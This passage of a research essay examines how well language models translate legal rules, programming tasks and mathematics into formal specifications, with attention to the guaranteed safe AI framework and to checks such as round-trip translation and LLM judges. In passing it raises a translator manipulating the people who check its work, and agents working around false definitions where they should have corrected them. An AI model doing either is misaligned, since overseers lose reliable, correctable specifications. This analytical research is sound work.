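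One disagreement was about unfair terms in consumer contracts. EU law gives consumers special protection against terms they didn't individually negotiate. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not negotiated only if the company had drafted it in advance and couldn't prove that the term had been negotiated. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 treated either condition as enough. Vernie and Grabmair say Kimi was wrong, because the rule about proof is a procedural safeguard for consumers and not an extra condition they have to meet. Kimi's error came from missing knowledge, which a legal commentary could supply.

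The other disagreement was about the EU's AI Act, which bans some systems that use biometric data to sort people by race. In the test case, a company sells such a system to the police. The trees from four models treated this as prohibited, and the trees from four others did not. The ban has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement, and the trees differed on whether police use is enough by itself or the data must also be lawfully acquired. The European Commission, in its guidelines, and civil-society groups also disagree about how to read the exception, and Vernie and Grabmair take no side.

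The models were given only the text of the article, and some might have chosen differently if they had also been given the guidelines. But the commentators have access to all the relevant documents and still disagree, so the meaning is unsettled and more knowledge can't settle it. A well-informed translator can help by recognizing the dispute and setting out both readings, but somebody with authority has to choose between them. Horner and colleagues point out that in some countries only courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, and only when it comes up in a case.

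It is hard to tell from disagreement alone which of the two causes is responsible. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately formalized the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. When they repeated the task with an agreed vocabulary, the share rose to between 26% and 53%. Much of the first disagreement was therefore about what to call things, and some of the rest may have been about style.

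A reasonable test is whether competent people still disagree about actual cases once they have all the relevant information and time to discuss it. If they do, a more knowledgeable translator won't resolve the disagreement and may hide it, since each of the eight trees for the AI Act gives a definite answer.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

These difficulties matter for the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI". It has a world model, which explicitly describes an AI system's effects, and a safety specification, which describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system's outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't. In Jackson's terms, the safety specification is the requirement R, and the world model supplies the domain knowledge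 K.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to write some world models by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, they suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program for experts to audit, or a learning system could infer a range of possible models from data.

They would also carry any doubt about the world model into the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that provably satisfies the specification for n steps will then satisfy it in reality with probability at least

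(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should prove safety for every one. This could work for a car near a pedestrian without modeling the pedestrian's psychology. The pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, so the car has to be slow enough to stop. The approach seems much less promising for a chatbot, because a reader could do almost anything with its advice, and hardly any advice is safe whatever the reader does.

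"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of producing a safety specification on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write formulas for limited properties. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide when the human concepts in it apply. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the specification and people audit all of them. A specification at level 7 would cover everything people might want in every context.

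At Level 4, a specification can still depend on general knowledge. `G(¬harm)` is a well-formed LTL formula, but if a neural network determines when `harm` is true, a proof shows only that the AI system avoids whatever the network classifies as harm. The network needs the broad knowledge of people that the formula doesn't contain.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm might work in normal situations, but a capable system that optimizes for the substitute may find situations where it doesn't match real harm. Dalrymple and colleagues still think people may be able to specify harm well enough, at least for particular uses, and they suggest using several specifications where no single one is adequate.

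### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Its supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He still considers formal verification a valuable part of a larger portfolio.

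His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require proof that the products of DNA-making machines are safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so he thinks such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

That objection is about missing knowledge, but other critics of the framework have raised one that is partly about unsettled meaning. Proving that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would require a definition of misinformation, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong context. With a perfect simulation of everyone who sees the photograph, people would still have to decide whether posting it counts as misinformation.

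Supporters reply that a world model can leave out most details as long as it never rules out something that could really happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, scientists could try to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which might not require simulating a human body. This test would reject some useful sequences, including some gene therapies, but supporters think the extra caution justifies rejecting them. A machine could also be limited to making only what is on a list approved by biologists.

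The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues contains an easy and a hard version of the DNA problem. The easy version requires a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The hard version requires a machine that rejects any sequence people could use to make something harmful, so it depends on what people might do with the sequence. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much stronger against the hard version.

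Supporters and critics disagree less about harm to people in general than their argument suggests. Supporters have said that the approach suits problems with well-understood science, such as running an electricity grid or securing software, but isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. They would specify the states a particular system must avoid, without trying to formalize everything people value. Critics answer that this excludes many of the dangers supporters cite when arguing that guarantees are urgent. The critics seem right, although a secure electricity grid would still be worth having if dangerous AI systems were trying to attack it.

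When this exchange took place in early 2025, the framework's supporters accepted that there was no compelling demonstration of it yet and pointed to projects that had only recently received funding. One of the framework's smaller ideas, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, was that AI could find cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Vernie and Grabmair's method has since done this for legal texts, but it has no world model, proves nothing about an AI system's behaviour, and can't find an error that all the candidates share.

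### Requirements that need case-by-case judgement

The strong claim is least plausible for rules that somebody has already turned into measurements, such as the German rule against stopping less than three metres from a solid white line. Disputes like the one over the AI Act also give it little support, because general knowledge can't settle them, and once a court or legislature has settled them, a narrow translator can use the answer.

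The claim looks most plausible when someone has to apply a requirement case by case, in situations that nobody can list beforehand, and a stricter substitute would make the system useless. Nobody can list all the "exceptional cases" in which drivers may cross the line, but a car that never crossed it would still be useful. The car would sometimes wait a long time behind a broken-down lorry, but its designers could do without a general model of what is exceptional.

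A medical chatbot that must never give harmful advice can't simply avoid all advice that could harm someone, because that would rule out almost all advice. A drug dose that helps one patient can injure another whose kidneys work badly, and a warning about side effects can frighten someone out of a treatment they need. A list of dangerous topics would miss most such cases. A system that knows a lot about medicine and people should catch more of them, though doctors would still disagree about some.

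None of the studies above tested this argument by comparing a narrow translator with a general one on requirements of this kind. If the argument is right, proof-only AI would need more than a general system to write the specification. Someone or something would have to keep judging what counts as harm in each new conversation, so there would never be a finished specification to give to the prover.

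## Formalizing mathematics and programming tasks, where little physical knowledge is needed

Programming exercises and mathematics are a useful comparison with aircraft and traffic law because formalizing most of them takes little knowledge of the physical and social world. Specifying a program that picks the largest number from a list, for example, doesn't require the extensive knowledge of medicine and people needed to specify harmless medical advice. If translators get these tasks wrong too, then a lack of knowledge about the world can't be the only reason they fail.

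Some of these tasks still require a little knowledge of the world. One of the exercises below involves dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy, so a translator needs to know something about calendars. But such facts are few, and an exercise can state them.

### An audit of 161 programming tasks

CLEVER is a collection of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Each task has an English description and a formal reference specification written by a person. A system has to write its own formal specification from the description, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program satisfies the reference. In the original tests in 2025, no system completed all four steps on more than one task.

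*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three general language models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each ran as an agent that could edit files, search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages.

To compare two specifications, let P(f, x) mean that program f gives an acceptable result on input x according to the agent's specification, and let Q(f, x) mean the same according to the reference. The agent has to prove

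∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

The agent passes if Lean accepts its proof that exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications. If the agent doesn't find a proof, the test doesn't show why. Either specification could be wrong, both could be reasonable readings of the English, or the agent might have missed a proof that exists.

So Sosso and colleagues also had the agents explain their failures, with arguments or counterexamples. They called a specification "valid" if the agent judged it an admissible reading of the English, whether or not it matched the reference, and "accepted" if the agent proved the match. The table counts a task if the system succeeded in any of its runs:

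| Model | Valid (of 161) | Accepted (of 161) | Accepted, sound references only (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) | 65 (81.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) | 58 (72.5%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) | 44 (55.0%) |

Most of the gap between "valid" and "accepted" comes from the references. The audit found errors in 80 of them. For 13 other tasks, the reference was sound, but the English could reasonably be read another way, and Claude never produced a specification that matched the reference. Sosso and colleagues sent these findings to the CLEVER team, which reviewed and accepted each one.

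The list of errors came from Claude's runs, but the other two models mostly agreed with it. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 found fault with 77 of the 81 tasks on Claude's list, which also included one task with a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 was somewhat overcritical, faulting eight references that Claude's list treats as sound.

The figures for valid specifications are less reliable. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each specification judged it, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected these judgements only for Claude. The CLEVER team confirmed that the references were wrong, but that doesn't show that the agents' specifications were right. Some of Claude's specifications proved defective only later, when it tried to write programs that satisfied them. The table also combines two runs for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 and three for Claude. In the first run, which used a minimal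 prompt, 91.3% of specifications were valid for Claude, 84.5% for GPT-5.4 and 75.2% for Kimi K2.5.

### Mistakes in the human-written references

One task depends on the largest prime number in a list. The reference should pick out a prime p from the list such that, for every prime q in the list,

q ≤ p

The specification is meant to select the largest prime in a list, but its inequality is reversed, so it selects the smallest. Given the list 4, 7, 11, it selects 7 instead of 11. Its writer surely knew what "largest" means, so more knowledge of numbers wouldn't have prevented the mistake, though trying the specification on one example might have.

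Another task asks for a remainder after division by p. In simplified form, the first line below is the reference and the second is what it should have been:

```
p > 0 ∧ result = a mod p
p > 0 → result = a mod p
```

The first line requires p to be positive and the result to be the right remainder. The second requires the right remainder only if p is positive. Since p is part of the program's input, no program can satisfy the first line for every input: when p is 0, the line is false whatever the program returns.

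Fifteen references use "and" where they need "if", or make a similar mistake with the two. Twelve lack parentheses, so Lean groups the parts of the formula differently than the writer intended. Others are wrong because subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean and 34 contain errors of meaning, like the reversed inequality, with two containing both.

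Claude made different mistakes. It almost never misused Lean's notation, but it sometimes left out part of what the English required. In its first run, ten of its specifications had errors of its own making. That number fell to two in the second run, when Sosso and colleagues gave it example inputs, test cases and general guidelines, such as how to treat edge cases. A copy of Claude wrote the guidelines after studying the first run's output.

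Some of the faulty references are also far too weak. For one task, a program that answers "YES" to every input satisfies the reference. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the faulty references and proved that the programs satisfied them. GPT-5.4 did so for 33 and Kimi K2.5 for 24. Lean correctly accepted all these proofs.

This matters for proof-only AI because the usual way to keep a powerful AI out of the specification is to have people write it. Half of CLEVER's human-written reference specifications were wrong, even though each describes a single short function and requires little knowledge of the world. Engineers specifying a satellite may take more care than people writing a benchmark, but they work with much longer texts and also have to get the physics right.

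### Tasks with two defensible readings

In two of the 13 ambiguous tasks, the program must select certain items from a list. The reference allows any order, while Claude's specifications require the original order. Most programmers would probably expect that, but the English doesn't require it. The task about dates leaves unclear whether March can be written as "3" or only as "03".

In a harder case, the program must find a root of a polynomial, a value of x at which the polynomial equals zero. The reference accepts an approximate root, though the description doesn't mention approximation. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root, which is what the description literally means. No program can meet that requirement, because CLEVER requires the program to return a fraction, and the only real root of x³ + 2, for example, isn't a fraction.

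Technical knowledge would have helped here, since someone used to numerical programming might have guessed that an approximation was intended. But it wouldn't have revealed how close the approximation had to be. The reference uses one tolerance, and others would have been just as reasonable.

Listing every reading did little to solve this problem when Sosso and colleagues tried it with Claude on the 105 tasks for which its second run hadn't produced an accepted specification. Claude wrote 290 candidates, up to four per task. Only 15 matched the reference, and these covered 11 tasks. Many of the references for the other tasks were faulty, so a specification shouldn't match them. But even among the 80 tasks with sound references, the extra candidates raised the number of accepted specifications only from 61 to 65. This fits Lahiri's point that the user is the only oracle, since a capable translator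 can produce several good readings and still miss the one the writer had in mind.

### Single mathematical statements

Mathematicians define their terms more carefully than people who write programming exercises, but translators also make mistakes with mathematics. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier collection, FormalMATH, in which a check for meaning rejected 60.7% of the statements that Lean had accepted as well formed.

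Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs of informal and formal statements and sorted the errors into 28 categories. These fall into three groups:

- Semantic errors change the mathematical content. For example, a translator writes "for all" instead of "there exists", or confuses an upper bound with a maximum that a function reaches.
- Constraint errors change the conditions under which the statement holds, for example by omitting that a variable must be positive.
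- Implementation errors come from differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics. The formula looks right on paper, but Lean computes something else, as with 3 − 5.

All three groups also occur among CLEVER's references. They resemble some of the errors in temporal logic, where models dropped half of a requirement or misplaced a "not". A translator can make any of these mistakes despite knowing every relevant fact about the subject.

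### Failures in larger mathematical projects

Two projects from 2026 translated whole books, in which the relevant information is spread over many pages. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to translate a logic textbook by Jean Gallier into more than 85,000 lines of Lean.

In the second, larger project, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *FORMATHEORIA*) translated parts of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification's proof is scattered over hundreds of papers and books. In about seven months, the project produced over 994,000 lines of Lean from 15 books and papers, 12 of which the system found by following references.

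Agents in both projects missed assumptions that the author had stated far from where they applied. A textbook may contain a sentence such as "in the rest of this section, it will be assumed that…", and every later theorem in the section depends on it. Feng and colleagues found that agents often overlooked or dismissed such sentences. In the group theory project, an agent translated a result from page 84 of a book by Thomas Peterfalvi. The result is about a group called S, which Peterfalvi had selected on page 75. The first translation left out the properties that came with this choice, so the prover couldn't prove the statement. Another agent compared the two pages and added the missing context.

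Other theorems became trivially true. In one of Peterfalvi's results, the translator put the conclusions into a bundle of data that the theorem took as an assumption. In effect, the book's theorem was "if A, then B" and the Lean version was "if A and B, then B", which the prover had no difficulty proving. The mistake became apparent only when a later proof needed the theorem to obtain B, but applying the theorem required B first. Feng and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a definition becomes so loose that unintended objects satisfy it and later results become easy to prove for the wrong reasons.

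Later work can also rest on a wrong definition. Gallier's textbook has a rule for proving that something is true of everything. For example, to prove that every number has some property, a mathematician can show that an arbitrary number x has it. This works only if the argument assumes nothing special about x. Otherwise, someone could assume that x is even and conclude that all numbers are even. In the book, this condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the rule anyway. When agents later failed to prove a theorem that depended on the rule, they couldn't tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition.

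According to Feng and colleagues, agents that inherit a false definition tend to work around it instead of correcting it. These workarounds make more statements unfaithful, and eventually somebody has to undo the whole chain of workarounds. A false definition in mathematics is like a wrong entry in the satellite dictionary, except that each workaround adds another error.

Conventions cause trouble when a source leaves them implicit or when two sources differ. Peterfalvi's book and another by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman both define "type I maximal subgroups", but one requires a condition to hold for every subgroup of a certain kind and the other for at least one. A known theorem shows that the two definitions are equivalent here, but the equivalence still had to be proved in Lean, which the prover did without help. Gallier's textbook has a simpler case, where one chapter covers only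 formulas in a particular form. It mentions this restriction only in passing, so the translator has to recognize that it belongs in the formal definition.

Sometimes the source was wrong. The prover kept failing on one result from the book by Bender and Glauberman until people investigated and found that a definition had the letter M where it should have had H. Peterfalvi's book contains the same misprint. A translation that kept the M would match the text but not the intended definition. Peterfalvi also omitted from one result the condition that a certain number is odd, which is true wherever he uses the result. An agent added the condition on its own. Such corrections are useful when the author's intent is clear from the surrounding argument. They are riskier in a list of engineering requirements, where there may be no proof to reveal that a plausible correction is wrong.

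### How often the larger projects went wrong

Feng and colleagues recorded more than 600 issues, and their experts rewrote about 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and central theorems. The experts, who had graduate training in logic and programming languages and experience with Lean, spent about six person-months on this work.

Nie and colleagues report that, in the parts of the project that needed repairs, agents modified 284 of 10,417 Lean definitions and theorems, or 2.7%. This isn't an error rate, because one mistake can require several changes and an unsolved problem may lead to none. Three sections of Peterfalvi's book accounted for 219 of the 284. Across the 14 sections of the book's first part, repairs were more closely associated with a section's number of links to other sections than with its size.

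Reviews of the translations found problems more often. In that part of the book, 11 of the 14 sections were sent back at least once after independent review. In a trial with ten definitions and theorems, six translations were correct without review, and nine were correct when the translator received a reviewer's comments. With improved review instructions, all ten were correct. Ten is too few to estimate a rate, but the trial suggests the translator could often fix its mistakes once a reviewer pointed them out.

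Feng and colleagues turned their translation into a benchmark to test other models. They gave seventeen models passages from the textbook, along with the Lean code those passages depended on. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, matched the reference on 20.3% of items. This probably understates their ability, because the program that compares the translations is conservative and can reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. CLEVER's test similarly rejects a valid specification that doesn't match the reference. Newer models may also do better.

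When Feng and colleagues added irrelevant definitions to the input, every model they tested did worse, although the passage to be translated was no harder. Passages that relied on a figure or informal notation were the hardest. Letting the models work in several steps with error messages produced more code that Lean accepted, but on whole subsections it didn't increase the share of correct translations.

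So most of the missing information was in the book. The models needed to find it, recognize that it applied and keep it consistent over hundreds of definitions. More knowledge of physics or people wouldn't have helped. The same may be true of some failures with long engineering documents, where a condition on page 12 can govern a requirement on page 30. A model that misreads such a requirement doesn't necessarily lack a general world model.

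Formalizing mathematics requires knowledge of the subject, which is much less than general knowledge of the world but more than a list of terms could supply. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, serves as a kind of domain model because it contains exact definitions that a translator can use, but somebody has to extend it when a text introduces new ideas. The translator also has to understand enough logic to see that a rule with a missing condition would let someone prove false statements.

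### Specialized and general models

The agents in the CLEVER audit and the textbook project all use general language models, but comparisons with specialized models don't establish that formalization needs a general model.

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested five general models and three specialized provers on algebra problems that people had already stated in Lean. With 64 attempts at each of 150 textbook exercises, the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 62.7%, OpenAI's general model o3 solved 51.3%, and the specialized Kimina-Prover solved 36.0%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and o3 each solved three of 100 harder problems, and no model solved any of the 100 hardest.

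The models in this test had to prove statements, not translate them, so the scores are only indirect evidence on the question. One finding is more relevant, because most of the models first worked out a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then rewrote it in Lean. Experts found that the ordinary-language proofs were correct much more often than the Lean versions. The most common problems in the rewriting were invented names for Mathlib results and a weak command of Lean.

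Jiang and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with DeepSeek-R1, a general model from the same company. The specialized model was worse at reconsidering its own reasoning in ordinary language, and fewer of its informal proofs were correct. But it solved 62.7% of the textbook exercises in Lean, while R1 solved 34.7%. Specialization seems to have improved the model's ability to write proofs in Lean but somewhat weakened its informal reasoning, and formalization needs both skills.

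More recent general models did better in an earlier experiment by Sosso and colleagues, which also tested only proofs. It used 32 CLEVER tasks and 183 tasks from VERINA, a similar benchmark, all with correct specifications and programs:

| System | CLEVER (of 32) | VERINA (of 183) |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent (Claude with additional tools) | 32 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with Lean tools | 31 | 136 |
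| Aristotle, specialized in formal proof | 28 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover, specialized in formal proof | 7 | 34 |

Kimina-Prover wrote each proof in a single attempt and couldn't use Lean's error messages, so its low score isn't a fair measure of specialized systems. Aristotle, which searches for proofs step by step, came close to Claude. On the VERINA tasks, the additional tools made a difference of 23 tasks, while Claude with Lean tools led Aristotle by four. The tools may therefore matter more than whether the system is general.

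A narrow model can also do well at checking translations. Wang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to judge whether a Lean statement matches the original, and to identify, locate and correct any error. They report that it clearly outperformed general language models, with an F1 score of 0.88 for judging whether statements match. But its main test came from the same collection as its training examples, which gave it an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, had produced those training examples by inserting errors into correct statements, so the small model's skill came partly from a general one. AlphaProof likewise learned from statements that a Gemini-based system had translated.

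*MechGeo* (2026) describes another approach, which puts a general model inside a specialized program for Euclidean geometry. The program gives the model a fixed structure and sends it Lean's error messages. It increased the share of statements that Lean accepted for several model families, with at most five model calls per problem. Lean can't check whether a statement is faithful to the original problem, so three experts separately judged this for 200 statements written with Claude Opus 4.8. As with the templates for satellite requirements, even strong general models produced more usable output when someone had already worked out the structure of the field.

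The most direct way to compare general models with specialized translators is to give both the same informal statements and judge whether their translations are faithful. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) does this with general models including GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and specialized translators including Herald, Kimina-Autoformalizer and StepFun-Formalizer. Such a comparison can help an engineer choose a model, but even a wide lead for the general models wouldn't show that their generality caused it. They are also likely to be larger and newer, and their developers have spent far more on training them.

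### Whether generality is needed or only used

The most capable models today are general because companies want one product that can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters. Once such a model exists, a research team has little reason to build a narrow translator from scratch. The general model includes knowledge of cooking and politics, whether or not that knowledge helps it translate into Lean. So the success of general models shows that general knowledge is compatible with good translation, and perhaps that using a general model is the easiest way to get good translation.

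The specialized models are usually general language models trained further on mathematics or Lean. DeepSeek, for example, built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the same general base model as DeepSeek-R1. Like the small models in LTLGuard, specialized models therefore usually have broad knowledge, so they don't show that formalization is possible without a general world model.

This habit of starting from a broad model gives the strong claim some support, because training on mathematics alone might be cheaper if a model could learn to read mathematical English that way. Developers may have found that broad reading helps with grammar, unusual phrasing and the many ways of saying "unless". But this would be general knowledge of language, which a model could have without knowing much about aircraft, disease or human motives. The term "general world model" covers both kinds of knowledge, but at least in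 mathematics, the case for needing knowledge of language is much stronger.

A better experiment would train two models of the same size on the same amount of text. One would get the usual broad mixture, and the other would get mathematics, programming and enough ordinary prose to learn the language, with as little as possible about people and current events. Both would use the same Lean tools to translate the same books, and experts would judge whether each translation was faithful without knowing which model wrote it. If the second model did about as well, that would be good evidence against the strong claim in mathematics and programming. The result would also be useful for proof-only AI, because a translator that knows little about people should be less able to manipulate the people who check its work.

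## What automatic checks of a translation can and cannot detect

Expert review of translations is slow, as the logic textbook project showed, so researchers would like a program to do at least part of it. A proof checker can't judge whether a translation is faithful, because it never uses the informal text. LTLGuard's consistency check can't either, because it only compares the formulas with one another. Researchers have therefore tried translating formulas back into English, running specifications on examples, and having a language model assess the translation.

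### Translating there and back

The method of Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, needs no reference answer. It starts from a rule in English and has four steps:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English without access to the original rule.
3. The model translates this new English text into a second formula.
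4. A solver called Z3 searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

If the rule fails, a language model compares all four texts and picks the earliest step that changed the meaning. The system then redoes that step and any later ones, for up to three rounds.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from the state's hunting and fishing law. For each area of law, every prompt included a fixed vocabulary, which the team had drafted by hand, extended with a language model and then edited. These are the shares of rules that passed:

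| Rules and translating model | Before repair | After repair | After repair, with Claude locating the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Hunting and fishing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Hunting and fishing, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

The increase after repair doesn't show how many more formulas became correct. On the traffic rules, Claude attributed the error to the first translation in only 25% of its diagnoses. In the rest, the system rewrote the back-translation or the second formula, which can remove a false alarm but leaves the first formula, the one people would use, unchanged.

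One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had a detail wrong. Most of the failures were therefore false alarms, but passing is some evidence of faithfulness, though the sample is tiny.

A deeper limitation is that the original rule affects the second formula only through the first. If steps 2 and 3 worked perfectly, every rule would pass, even if the first formula were about something else entirely. The check is informative today presumably because rules that cause errors in step 3 tend to have caused errors in step 1 too. As models get better at steps 2 and 3, a pass should therefore become weaker evidence that step 1 was correct.

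The request to remove duplicates from a list shows how a round trip can agree on a wrong reading. Suppose the user wants every repeated number to disappear entirely:

1. The model misreads the request and writes a formula that requires exactly one copy of each number in the list.
2. It translates this back as "Return one copy of each number that occurs in the list."
3. It turns that sentence into the same formula as before.
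4. Z3 finds no difference, and the translation passes.

The first step removed the ambiguity by choosing the wrong reading. The back-translation is clearer than the user's request, so nothing in it would lead the model to a different reading the second time.

Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the same thing happens when the first translation drops a condition. The back-translation won't include the condition, so neither will the second formula. They also used BART, a small language model, to compare each original rule with its back-translation. Across all their repair experiments, BART rated the two as contradictory or unrelated for 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. They consider BART unreliable on legal text, but this comparison at least uses the original rule.

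### Testing a specification against examples

A specification for a program can also be tested before anyone writes the program. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, starts from a set of tests T. Each test is a pair (i, o), in which o is a correct output for the input i. He measures two properties:

- A specification is sound with respect to T if it accepts every pair in T.
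- Its completeness with respect to T is the share of altered pairs that it rejects, where an altered pair (i, o′) has the same input but a changed output.

A specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound and has a completeness of 0. One that rejects everything isn't sound.

In Lahiri's main example, a program has to find the common elements of two lists, a and b. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One part forbids repeated numbers in the result, and the other is

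∀x. x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

This requires every number in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require every number in both lists to be in the result. Replacing → with ↔ adds the missing half. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5], and the two versions behave like this:

| Result | With → | With ↔ |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accepted | accepted |
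| [4] | accepted | rejected |
| [ ] (the empty list) | accepted | rejected |
| [6] | rejected | rejected |

The empty list passes the first version because it contains no number that could break the rule. A program that always returns an empty list would therefore satisfy GPT-4's specification, and a verifier could prove that it does. Human reviewers had given this specification their highest rating, but its completeness score was only 0.6.

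Lahiri's tool checked 64 specifications and found at least two more that reviewers had rated too highly. One specification, for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any answer at least as large as the true one.

GPT-4 also misread the task about duplicates, keeping one copy of each repeated number when the task was to remove every copy. The tests expose this mistake because their expected outputs reflect what the person who set the task wanted, and even one such example can supply information that a round trip can't.

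The scores depend heavily on the choice of tests, and tests can be wrong. Some specifications failed because the people who prepared the tests had made copying errors, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25. The scores also depend on how the outputs are altered. Lahiri's tool made simple random changes, such as dropping a number from a list, and Lahiri later argued that the changes should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

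Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found a source of realistic mistakes. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, contestants can submit "hacks", inputs designed to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. The team used official tests and hacks to check specifications for 581 problems. (They use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri.)

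GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should have for 77% of the problems, but they also rejected everything they should have for only 58%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all the tests on 78% of the problems. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. It could write a correct Python program for 153 of them, so lack of understanding doesn't explain most of its failures.

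### Language models as judges

A simpler check is to show a language model the requirement and the formula and ask whether they match. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications this way, it accepted 49 (26%), although Agarwal and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in each.

One possible reason is that the requirement influences how the model interprets the formula. After processing "sort a list", a model may interpret the formula as a specification of sorting and fail to detect that the formula permits an empty result. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, therefore use one model to describe the formula in English without access to the requirement, and another to compare this description with the requirement. In one of their examples, a program should remove the first element of a list. The first model described the specification as keeping everything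 except the last element, and the second model correctly flagged the mismatch.

They tested this on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formula, in Dafny, Lean, and the proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq. In a third of the pairs, they had rewritten the formula without changing its meaning, so a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score averages the percentage of faithful formulas accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones rejected. The two-model method scored between 88 and 93, depending on the language. A single judge scored 80 to 84, or 83 to 89 with extra guidance. When the describing model could read the requirement, the share of unfaithful formulas that the method caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

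Better judges seem to need the extra step less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 on its own. With extra guidance, it came within a point of a version of the two-step method in all four languages, ahead in two and behind in two. But the formulas were short, and many of the planted errors were crude. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the unfaithful formulas were negations of the correct one.

English descriptions can also hide a difference between two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives a Java example in which a program inserts an element into a list and should then find it at the chosen position. Two candidate formulas compare the elements differently, and one fails if the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for "no object". In English, both say that the element at that position "equals the inserted element",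 and the judge gave the faulty candidate a perfect score.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) develops a theory of systems that rely on imperfect checks, called proxies. A model writes a formalization and revises it until all the checks pass or it runs out of attempts. Some checks use a theorem prover, and others are language models that each judge one aspect of faithfulness.

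Let c be the share of problems for which the system returns a correct formalization that passed every check, and w the share for which it returns an incorrect one that passed. Now add a check that rejects a share f of those correct formalizations and accepts a share m of those incorrect ones. The new share of incorrect formalizations that pass, w′, then satisfies

m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f

For example, if c = 0.6, w = 0.1, f = 0.05 and m = 0.4, then w′ is between 0.04 and 0.13. An extra check can therefore make the results worse, because when the check rejects a correct draft, the system keeps revising and may produce a wrong draft that passes.

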